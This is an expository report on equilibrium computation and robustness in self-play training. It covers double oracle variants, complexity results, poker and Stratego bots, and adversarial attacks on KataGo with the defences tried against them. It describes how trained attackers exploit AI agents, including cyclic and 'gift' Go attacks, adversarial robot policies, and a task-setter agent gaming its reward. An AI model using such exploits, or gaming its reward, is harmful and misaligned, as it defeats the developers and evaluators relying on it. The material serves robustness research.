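Online Double Oracle, which Le Cong Dinh and colleagues published in 2022, combines the short strategy lists of double oracle with multiplicative weights. Both players keep updating the weights of the strategies they have found instead of solving each restricted game. A player who finds a new best response adds it to their list and resets all their weights to be equal. After $T$ rounds the error is of order $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$, where $k$ is the number of strategies on the longer final list.

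Wang and colleagues observed in November 2026 that the reset discards information unnecessarily. Average losses are linear in the opponent's mixed strategy, so the total loss a new strategy would have suffered over the past $\tau$ rounds is $\tau$ times its loss against the opponent's average strategy. One evaluation is therefore enough to calculate the weight the new strategy would have had if the player had known it from the start. If two existing strategies have weights 2 and 1, and the new one's calculated weight is 3, their algorithm, Virtual Double Oracle, plays the three with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, while a reset would give each 1/3.

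This removes the factor $\ln k$ and brings the error to order $\sqrt{k/T}$, provided that new strategies do not receive almost all of the play when they enter the population. The number of rounds needed for a given error is then proportional to $k$, whereas with a complete list of $n$ actions it is proportional to $\ln n$. Since $\ln 10^{100}$ is about 230, a population of a few hundred strategies may need as many rounds as a complete list of $10^{100}$ actions, although each round takes less work with the shorter list.

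The bound covers deviations only to strategies that the algorithm has already found. An attack it has not found can still do more damage, and the proof does not establish how soon the oracle will find it. In tests on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, Virtual Double Oracle had found the strategies needed for an equilibrium after about 20 best-response queries, compared with about 55 when the weights were reset. But when Wang and colleagues made the best responses faulty, by replacing 10% of the oracle's action choices with random ones, Virtual Double Oracle ended up more exploitable than the version with resets in two larger card games, because it relied too heavily on a noisy history. Giving the history a fiftieth of its weight in the exponent fixed this, but they picked that discount after seeing the results. Trained attackers are also faulty best responses, so a developer would have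 to pick a discount before seeing the results.

### Why the current strategy keeps moving

The guarantees for multiplicative weights and fictitious play apply to the players' strategies averaged over training. The strategies at the end of training, often called the last iterates, can be much worse. In fictitious play, each round's choice is a single action, so a developer that deployed the last round's defender in the email-and-web game would get an exploitability of 2/3 or 8/3, however long training had lasted.

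Multiplicative weights changes strategies gradually, but they still circle the equilibrium. Suppose both players start by choosing email or web with equal probability. The attacker does better with email, so it shifts towards email, and the defender guards email more. Once the defender guards email more than two thirds of the time, web becomes the better target and the attacker shifts back towards it. When fewer than a third of attacks target email, the defender also moves towards web, and the cycle starts again.

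A short calculation shows that the circle does not even shrink. Suppose the game has an equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$ that uses every action, and measure the distance to it from the current pair $(x,y)$ by

$$D = \sum_i x_i^* \ln\frac{x_i^*}{x_i} + \sum_j y_j^* \ln\frac{y_j^*}{y_j} .$$

If both players update at once, one round of multiplicative weights raises $D$ by at least

$$\eta\,\big(x^{*\top} B\, y - x^\top B\, y^*\big) = \eta\,(v - v) = 0 .$$

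Both terms equal $v$ because, against an equilibrium strategy that uses every action, all of the opponent's actions earn the same payoff. The increase is strictly positive unless the players are already at an equilibrium. So the current pair of strategies drifts outwards while the average over the whole path settles near the middle.

A developer can deploy the average by storing past versions of the defender and choosing one at random for each task. Averaging the weights of the stored networks instead may produce something useless. In the game with loss $(x-y)^2$, the attacker's optimal strategy is to choose −1 or 1 by a coin toss. A defender at 0 loses 1 to either choice, but loses nothing to an attacker who plays their average, 0. A developer can also train a network to imitate the past versions. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) mentions fictitious self-play, a version of fictitious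 play for games with many steps. Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced a neural form in 2016, in which one network learns best responses and another learns to copy the average of the agent's past behaviour.

Regularization can make the last iterate converge. If each player gets an entropy bonus of strength $\tau$, the game has a single equilibrium, and suitably small updates spiral in towards it. This equilibrium approximates one of the original game. Entropy over $n$ actions lies between 0 and $\ln n$, so the bonus can offset a loss of at most $\tau\ln n$, and neither player can gain more than that by deviating there. With 1,000 actions, guaranteeing a tolerance of 0.01 this way requires $\tau$ to be about 0.0014. Weaker bonuses give better approximations but generally take longer to stop the cycling.

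### A fixed error in general-sum and robust games

The averaging argument fails when the game is not zero-sum, because the players' total losses no longer cancel. If the players use no-regret algorithms, the distribution of their joint play over all rounds still approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal may coordinate the players. But their separate average strategies need not be close to a Nash equilibrium.

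For small errors, the best general method is still the $n^{O(\log n)}$ algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each player replaces its exact equilibrium strategy with a uniform choice from a small multiple of $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ actions sampled from that strategy. With positive probability, every action's payoff against the sampled strategy is within about ε of its payoff against the original one, so the sampled strategies form an approximate equilibrium. At least one pair of samples of this size must therefore give an approximate equilibrium, and the algorithm tries all pairs until it finds one.

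This algorithm is not practical. The proof needs lists longer than $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ entries, but even lists of that length would have about 690 entries each for 1,000 actions and an error of 0.1. One player would have more than $10^{2000}$ such lists, far more than the roughly $10^{301}$ sets of actions that an exhaustive search for an exact equilibrium would consider.

Polynomial-time algorithms exist only for much larger errors. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best guarantee for two-player games is now about 0.31 of the payoff range. In the email-and-web game, where losses run from 0 to 4, that would let each player forgo 1.24, almost the whole value of the game. A defender that always guards email could be part of such an approximate equilibrium.

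Aviad Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* shows that the sampling algorithm is close to the best possible for small ε, assuming the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD. For some fixed ε > 0, whose size the theorem does not specify, finding an ε-equilibrium takes time $n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}}$. Under this hypothesis, End of the Line, the problem of finding another end of a path, takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(s)}$ on circuits of total size $s$. The tilde means that the exponent may fall short of $s$ by logarithmic factors.

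A constant error is hard to handle in such a proof because it can blur the difference between neighbouring points on the path. Rubinstein encoded the points with an error-correcting code, which places neighbours far apart, and added a proof in the style of probabilistically checkable proofs, so that each strategy in the game has to check only a small part of a point. The resulting game has $n \approx 2^{\sqrt s}$ actions. If End of the Line takes about $2^s$ steps, then so does finding an approximate equilibrium of the game, which is about $n^{\log n}$ steps.

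Both the algorithms and the lower bound carry over to robust zero-sum games where each payoff has a range. Approximation therefore reduces the difficulty from PPAD-hard, as in the 2024 theorem, to slightly worse than polynomial, but robust equilibria are still not easy to compute for a small fixed error.

Approximate equilibria are harder to find in games with more players. Deng and colleagues proved that for any ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players at which finding an ε-equilibrium takes more than polynomial time, again under the hypothesis for PPAD. Every set of strategies is a 1-equilibrium, so this result applies even to very weak guarantees. They also describe games with many players in which finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for a small fixed ε, even though each player has two actions and interacts with only three others.

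### The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis

The original exponential-time hypothesis says that 3-SAT with $m$ variables takes time $2^{cm}$ for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI's refutation, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false*, has the date 17 October 2026 in the references of *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), and Anthropic's, *A $2^{o(n)}$ time algorithm for 3-SAT*, has the date 26 October. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

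$$2^{O(m \log\log m/\sqrt{\log m})} .$$

*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that OpenAI's computer-checked version has a slightly weaker bound, with $(\log\log m)^2$ in place of $\log\log m$. Either bound is enough to refute the hypothesis.

The saving is real but tiny. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the new exponent equals the old one at 65,536 variables and doesn't fall to half of it until $2^{256}$ variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the saving also disappears for problems whose natural translation into 3-SAT turns $n$ objects into about $n\log n$ variables.

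End of the Line can be translated more compactly, into a formula that describes a string, the gates that compute its successor and predecessor, and the condition that an arrow is missing on one side. The number of variables is proportional to the circuit size $s$, and a solver can recover the string by fixing one bit at a time. The new algorithms therefore solve End of the Line in time $2^{O(s\log\log s/\sqrt{\log s})}$. This refutes a strict version of the PPAD hypothesis that would require $2^{cs}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. It does not refute the version Rubinstein used, which, as Deng and colleagues point out, already allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent. The lower bound for approximate equilibria also still holds, because its $o(1)$ term absorbs these factors.

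By the same translation, a 3-SAT algorithm that took $2^{m^{0.99}}$ steps would solve End of the Line in about $2^{s^{0.99}}$ steps, which would refute the PPAD hypothesis as well. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, is equivalent to the claim that no such algorithm exists, for 0.99 or any other power below 1. Brunner and colleagues proved the equivalence and consider the hypothesis still plausible. They recommend it as a replacement for the refuted one and show that many lower bounds still hold under it, with a slightly smaller exponent. Anyone who relies on the PPAD hypothesis is also committed to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, and the events of October are a reason to be less confident in both.

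Cryptography provides separate support for the belief that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms. In *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) list a decade of results that derive hard PPAD problems from cryptographic assumptions. One assumes that finding short integer solutions in lattices is hard. Another assumes that a different lattice problem is hard and that repeated squaring cannot be sped up. Several of these results imply that typical instances drawn from some distribution are hard, not just the worst ones. If every PPAD problem had a fast algorithm, at least one assumption behind each of these results would be false, whether or not 3-SAT has one.

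Even if the PPAD hypothesis were false, a weaker lower bound for approximate equilibria might remain. Suppose End of the Line took only $2^{s^c}$ steps for some $c$ below 1. Rubinstein's game has about $2^{\sqrt s}$ actions, so finding its approximate equilibria would take about $n^{(\log n)^{2c-1}}$ steps, which is more than polynomial if $c$ is above 1/2. If $c$ is 1/2 or less, the construction would no longer rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for a small fixed error, although errors that shrink like $1/n$ would still be PPAD-hard.

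## Does self-play get close to equilibrium? Poker and Stratego

Self-play can get very close to equilibrium in a large game. In 2015, researchers reported that a program trained only against itself had come so close in a two-player form of poker that a perfect opponent could play it for a lifetime and still not be sure of a profit. They knew this because they could compute how much the program would lose, on average, to such an opponent. In bigger games, such as no-limit poker and Stratego, researchers can't calculate this exactly, and some programs with excellent match records have turned out to be highly exploitable.

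### Computing a worst case

Kuhn poker, a game with a jack, a queen and a king, shows how the calculation works. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card. The first player bets one more chip or passes. After a pass, the second player can bet or pass. A player who faces a bet calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

Suppose the first player never bluffs. It bets with the king, passes with the other two cards, and folds if the second player then bets. We can find the second player's best response by working out which cards the first player could hold at each decision. After a bet, the first player must hold the king, so the second player folds and loses one chip. After a pass, the first player will fold to any bet, so the second player bets and wins one chip. The first player has the king a third of the time, so the best response wins 1/3 of a chip per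 hand on average. At equilibrium the second player wins only 1/18, so the exploitability of never bluffing is 5/18.

In a game with more moves, the calculation starts from the last decisions and works backwards, weighting each hidden possibility by how likely the fixed strategy makes it. This avoids listing whole strategies, which would be impractical even for Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards and 288 decision points but more than $10^{86}$ deterministic strategies. For *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in 30 to 90 seconds for games with up to 29 billion states. Such calculations expose brittle agents. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these agents can score well against fixed opponents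 just by exploiting those opponents' particular flaws.

In much larger games, researchers have to build or train an opponent and see how much it wins. No opponent can win more on average than the best response would, so its average winnings minus the value of the game are a lower bound on exploitability. A big win proves that the agent is exploitable, but a small one may only mean that the opponent was weak.

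### The near-solution of limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em is two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. It has $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ decision points, or $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ after merging equivalent ones. Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote in 1997 that computers would probably never solve full-scale poker. In January 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had essentially solved the heads-up limit game.

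Their method was a form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which gives every decision point its own learner. For each action, the learner keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more that action would have won than the current strategy did. It then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. If the totals for folding, calling and raising are −500, 30 and 10, it never folds and calls three times as often as it raises. Low regret at every decision point implies low regret for the whole game, so the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium. Bowling and colleagues used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero. If folding starts to do better than the current strategy, the program folds again immediately instead of waiting for the total to climb back from −500.

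The computation ran on 200 machines for 68.5 days and used 900 core-years. After 1,579 passes through the entire game, the strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). This is much lower than the general theory guarantees. Even for players with only two actions each, the multiplicative-weights bound after 1,579 rounds is about 3% of the payoff range, or about 1,400 thousandths of a big blind in this game. CFR+ also did not need the usual averaging. The exploitability of its current strategies regularly approached zero, so Bowling and colleagues used those instead of their average.

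The remaining error is so small that someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, would still have roughly a 6% chance of finishing behind. Over about 61 million hands, this player would expect to win some 60,000 big blinds, with a standard deviation from luck of about 39,000.

An earlier program, Polaris, had beaten professionals at the same game in 2008. Later calculations showed that a perfect opponent would have beaten Polaris easily, winning about a quarter of a big bet per hand, according to course slides from Swarthmore College. A big bet is two big blinds, so Polaris was about 500 times as exploitable as the 2015 strategy.

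### No-limit bots that did worse than folding

Without fixed bet sizes, the game becomes far larger. The version in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. The leading bots of the time solved a smaller game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, then translated the solution back to the full game.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested several bots against a simple opponent called local best response. Local best response has access to the bot's strategy, so after every action it can calculate how likely the bot is to hold each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that neither player will bet again.

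Local best response is far from perfect. Against a bot that always calls, the best plan is to wait until all the cards are on the table and then bet everything if the odds are favourable, which wins about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response bets everything as soon as it is ahead and wins only 34. When Lisý and Bowling made it hold back until the last two of the four betting rounds, it won 49.

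The same restriction had a much larger effect against the competition bots. The table gives local best response's average winnings, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, when it could choose from 56 bet sizes:

| Bot | Free to bet in all rounds | Free to bet only in the last two |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

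A player who folds every hand loses 750. Judging by the first column alone, the two Hyperborean bots look better than that. In the second column, where the same bots faced a different opponent, all four were more than four times as exploitable as a player who always folds.

Match results did not show this. In the 2016 competition, the top three bots were within 0.024 big blinds of one another in head-to-head matches. Slumbot also beat Act1, even though local best response won less against Act1 than against Slumbot.

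The main problem was that the bots were built on simplified versions of the game. Recent bots had come close to equilibrium in those versions, but they grouped different hands together, which left errors that an opponent could exploit in the real game. Lisý and Bowling also tested a bot that distinguished every hand but considered only one bet size besides going all in. When the opponent was limited to the same betting options, a true best response won only 90 from the bot, while local best response lost 536 and so gave no evidence of a weakness. When local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403. The bot was close to equilibrium only against opponents limited to the bet sizes its designers had included.

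### Simple methods against equilibrium-finding ones

These poker programs stored their strategies in tables, which have stronger guarantees than neural networks. Many researchers believed that ordinary self-play would fail for neural networks in games with hidden information because best responses cycle, so they built neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. Rudolph and colleagues tested whether those versions are better than generic policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's weights in the direction that raises its expected reward.

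They used five games small enough for exact exploitability calculations but with 6 to 27 million information states, meaning situations that a player can tell apart. One was liar's dice, a bluffing game. The other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and a small connection game called Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The comparison covered seven algorithms:

- three generic policy-gradient methods: PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent
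- NFSP, based on fictitious play
- PSRO, based on double oracle
- ESCHER, based on CFR
- R-NaD, a specialised policy-gradient method that relies on regularization

Every algorithm had the same tuning budget in each game, 50 settings with three random starts each. Rudolph and colleagues then ran each of the five best settings from ten new random starts. The study's 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps each and took over 345,000 hours of processor time in total.

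The generic methods have no convergence proofs, but they had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal to one another. The other methods descend from algorithms with such proofs. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO did poorly in three, although some of its runs found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex. NFSP and R-NaD occasionally matched the generic methods but usually did worse.

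The generic methods do have some theoretical support. Magnetic mirror descent raises the expected payoff, pulls the strategy towards a reference such as random play, and limits the size of each update. PPO and PPG have similar features, and Rudolph and colleagues gave all three methods a stronger entropy bonus than is usual for single-agent training. The same pull towards randomness makes the current strategy converge in small zero-sum games. Earlier studies may have found PPO weak simply because their entropy bonus was too small.

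The study does not establish which family is best. Four of its five games are very similar, and Rudolph and colleagues tested only one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, although dozens exist. They also expected the generic methods to win, so they published all their tuning results for others to check. More training might change the ranking, because in preliminary runs every algorithm's exploitability still seemed to be falling after 10 million steps.

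### Superhuman at Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an estimate of $10^{535}$ possible game states. Poker programs can track the probability of each of an opponent's 1,326 possible hands, but a Stratego player has about $10^{33}$ possible starting arrangements, according to chrisg777's notes on a lecture by Samuel Sokota.

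DeepMind's DeepNash, which used R-NaD, reached the top three on a large online Stratego platform in 2022. Google DeepMind (2022) attributed this ranking to the program being close to equilibrium and therefore very hard to exploit. Although such a program should rank well, a high rank does not show that a program is close to equilibrium, as the case of Polaris in poker demonstrated.

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) then introduced Ataraxos, a much stronger agent produced for a few thousand dollars. One network learned to play through self-play, and a second learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces so that the agent could simulate candidate moves on plausible boards before choosing one. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos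 played 163 million training games, while DeepNash played about 34 times as many. Training took 16 graphics processors for a week, plus another four days on four processors for the guessing network. The updates started large and became smaller, partly to stop the agent from cycling.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. It also won 38 of 40 games against challengers at the 2025 world championship. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* reports that the agent's strategy stayed fixed throughout the series, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses and exploit them in later games. This made the match a small test of exploitability as well as strength. But 20 games give a human little time to find a flaw, whereas a trained attacker could play millions against a frozen copy. One loss in 20 is also statistically compatible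 with a true loss rate of up to about 25%, even against Niemeijer.

The recipe also works outside Stratego. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with plain policy-gradient self-play, using four GPUs for seven days. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The best version to deploy was a moving average of the network's weights during training, which mostly combines recent versions that are presumably similar enough to average safely.

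These two humans still won 26% and 36% of their games. In a fair game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees an average score of at least half against anyone, so the results are consistent with an agent close to equilibrium, but equally consistent with one that has a serious weakness neither player found.

### Fixed rules and known payoffs

None of these successes contradicts the PPAD-hardness of robust equilibria. Poker, Stratego and the games of Rudolph and colleagues are two-player zero-sum games with known payoffs, which are the easy case for computing equilibria. The obstacle in limit hold'em was the size of the game, which better algorithms and more hardware overcame.

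The comparison by Rudolph and colleagues is more relevant to the worst-case hardness of gradient-based training. In its five games, ordinary gradient-based methods reduced exploitability on modest hardware, so at least some games with millions of information states are far from the worst case.

Training also benefits from conditions that many real tasks lack. The rules of these games are fixed and specify every move an opponent can make. They also determine who wins, so an agent cannot raise its score by fooling an evaluator. Simulators are fast enough for millions of practice games. In the smaller games, researchers can also check whether training worked by computing how the agent would do against the strongest possible opponent.

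Open-ended tasks can fail on the first two counts. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) contrasts Go and chess, where self-play with enough computing power should lead to superhuman play, with a game in which one agent sets software tasks for another to solve. A clever enough task-setter can maximize its own reward while teaching the solver nothing useful, so progress stops. It is also impossible to compute a best response over all the messages an attacker might write to a language model, so the same agent can look safe or very vulnerable depending on the attacker, as the poker bots did.

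## Does resisting known attackers bound the worst case? Go

An agent that withstands every attacker it trained against can still lose to a new one. The most thorough evidence comes from Go, where superhuman programs lost most of their games to attackers too weak to beat human amateurs. Training the programs against those attackers stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat them, often with a small fraction of the programs' training compute. Go is a two-player zero-sum game with known payoffs, so the PPAD-hardness of robust equilibria can't explain these failures.

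### An opponent that never stands up

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make one particular opponent fail. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) demonstrated such policies against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. They trained each attacker against a frozen defender. Because a frozen defender is part of the attacker's environment, the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem and doesn't have to find an equilibrium. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the defenders' 680 to 1,360 million.

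In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An attacker playing the blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet it won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's view of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical one. This blinded runner beat the attacker 99% of the time, although it lost to the normal blocker more often than before. So the attacker had won by affecting what the runner saw rather than by physically blocking it. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result.

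Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, describes retraining the runner as a defense for 20 million steps, with half the games against the attacker and half against a normal opponent. The retrained runner resisted that attacker, but a new attacker beat it by tripping it. Gleave saw this as some progress, since the new attacker had to interfere physically.

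These robots were not very good at their games, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, was a better test.

### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo learns by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. Search is measured in visits per move, roughly the number of positions examined. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

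Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, let their attacker run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a running copy could, but without access to its weights. KataGo did not change during the attack. The attacker trained by playing against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict replies during its search.

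The first successful attacker left stones scattered in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass before capturing them. The attacker then passed too, ending the game, and under the computer rules KataGo got no points for that territory. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

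They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a different weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before losing the ring. A human would avoid this by capturing the small group first.

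This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. An equilibrium strategy would win at least half its games if it played each colour equally often, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 47 percentage points. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned the attack from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

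Training the cyclic attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is the computation an Nvidia V100 chip does in a day. Wang and colleagues estimated this to be 14% of KataGo's training compute, while a later estimate is 10%.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues chose Go for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025) because they expected robustness to be easier to achieve there than almost anywhere else. Go programs are far better than humans on average, while vision and language models often are not. Attackers can only make legal moves, and because the game is adversarial and zero-sum, playing well doesn't fundamentally conflict with being robust. The researchers also had a clear first target in the cyclic attack, since people can explain to a novice how to stop it.

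They wanted a program that would not make mistakes a human could easily correct, and that nobody could beat reliably with a small amount of training. They tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The compute figures come from the full version of the paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), and include the earlier training that each network built on:

| Defender | New attacker | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, relative to defender's |
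|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Tenth in the series | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separate, from an early attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
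| After nine rounds | Separate, from the original cyclic attacker | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

**Training on adversarial positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. A year later, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues beat it by training a cyclic attacker further. They also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This revives one of the attacker's dead groups.

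KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training. By May 2024, the cyclic attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic attacker against the May network for just 293 GPU-days. The retrained attacker won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues started with the original KataGo network and the cyclic attacker, then alternated for nine rounds between training the defender and training a new attacker. During its training, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With enough search, the final defender lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. They then trained one more attacker in the same series and two separate attackers that had never played the earlier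 defenders. All three beat the final defender at low search, but only the one from the series did well at high search.

This defence also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. The original KataGo network beat the final defender in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group of stones is safe, which could fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original cyclic attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536.

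The attacker used more compute than the defender, which had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The attacker's original training took 2,223 GPU-days, and retraining it took about 409 more. The experiment still shows that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness.

The win rates below half in the table don't prove that the defender is exploitable, since a copy of the defender would win half the games against it. But they do show that it fails the first of the two tests. An amateur could take over from the defender at the critical moment and defend against these attacks almost every time.

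### The cost of attack and defence

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days used to train the defenders. A developer who uses this method has to supply the compute for both, because the defender needs attacks to train on, while someone who wants to beat the finished program needs only one attack that works. The ratio therefore doesn't show that defenders have the advantage.

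The rounds do not show whether attacks were becoming harder to find. The compute used to train attackers rose and fell between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days per round. These figures are not comparable, because Tseng and colleagues stopped training some attackers after they had beaten a defender using 1,024 visits and others after they had beaten one using 16.

More search made attacks harder. The two separate attackers stopped improving before they could win often at 4,096 visits. But an attacker's lack of progress is weak evidence of safety. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against strong search. A developer who had stopped training it during that time might have concluded that KataGo was robust.

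### Why the defences failed

Nine rounds may have been too few. For a defender with 1,000 listed actions, multiplicative weights needs thousands of rounds to guarantee a result within 2% of the payoff range, and a Go program has far more strategies. The defenders were also making lasting progress. Each one could still beat the earlier attackers, partly because its training data included all the previous rounds. They were therefore not stuck in the cycle of the email-and-web game, where fixing one weakness reopens another. Choosing at random among the stored defenders would not have helped, since the last attacker beat every one of them, even at 4,096 visits.

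The attackers may also have been too narrow. Each began as a copy of the previous one, and all of them used some form of the cyclic attack. The gift attack started from an early attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. Several attackers in the series also seem to have got stuck. The eighth did poorly against the eighth defender once that defender used 16 visits, but the last attacker beat the same defender at 4,096 visits. The gap between the learned attacker and the strongest possible one, $\delta$ in the earlier bound on adversarial training, was therefore large in that round, and the defender could not learn to stop attacks that the learned attacker had not found.

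A third explanation is that the defenders learned too little from each attack. To a human, the cyclic attacks are variations on one idea, and the same defence works against all of them. The programs learned to handle versions with an inner group of a particular size or shape, then lost to others. If one round of training had taught them the general rule, they would have needed far fewer rounds and attackers.

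Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes to this, because an agent whose only opponent has the same strength and habits may never see the positions that expose its mistakes. But later work suggests that self-play is not the whole cause. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million human games, without self-play. On 24 existing games by the original cyclic attacker, they measured an attack probability of 70% for the ordinary convolutional network and 24% for one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers, so architecture seems to matter to some extent. The test is weak evidence about new attacks, though, since KataGo's earlier defences had also worked well against the original attacker.

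The last explanation, that equilibria are hard to compute, is not needed to explain why the programs kept losing to cyclic attacks. A defence against those attacks exists, is simple enough to teach a beginner, and does not require solving the game. Narrow attackers and poor generalization are more likely causes, and together they also explain why nine rounds were not enough. Hardness does still limit play in general. Perfect play in Go is out of reach because the game has around $10^{172}$ possible states, and training a neural network to play it may run into the worst-case hardness of finding even local equilibria.

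### Aiming for the equilibrium directly

Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods such as PSRO, which trains against a growing population of opponents, might discover and remove weaknesses like the cyclic one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this idea in a different two-player game. It found that agents from PSRO and from league training, which also uses many opponents, were generally harder to exploit than an agent trained without an opponent, but a newly trained attacker eventually beat every one of them in more than half of its games.

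*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the much stronger claim that its training method provably converges to an approximate equilibrium and so guarantees a minimum performance against any attacker. The method trains several pairs of agents at once, and each agent practises against whichever opponent in the population is currently strongest against it. In tests on simulated robots, Pong and StarCraft II, new attackers did no better on average against PATROL's agents than the opponents those agents had trained with, but they did better against agents from ordinary self-play. Training took a little under twice as long as self-play.

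Guo and colleagues note that the guarantee does not cover turn-based games such as Go or ensure any particular win rate. The proof also assumes that the population is large enough to contain the strongest possible opponent, while the experiments used only two pairs of agents.

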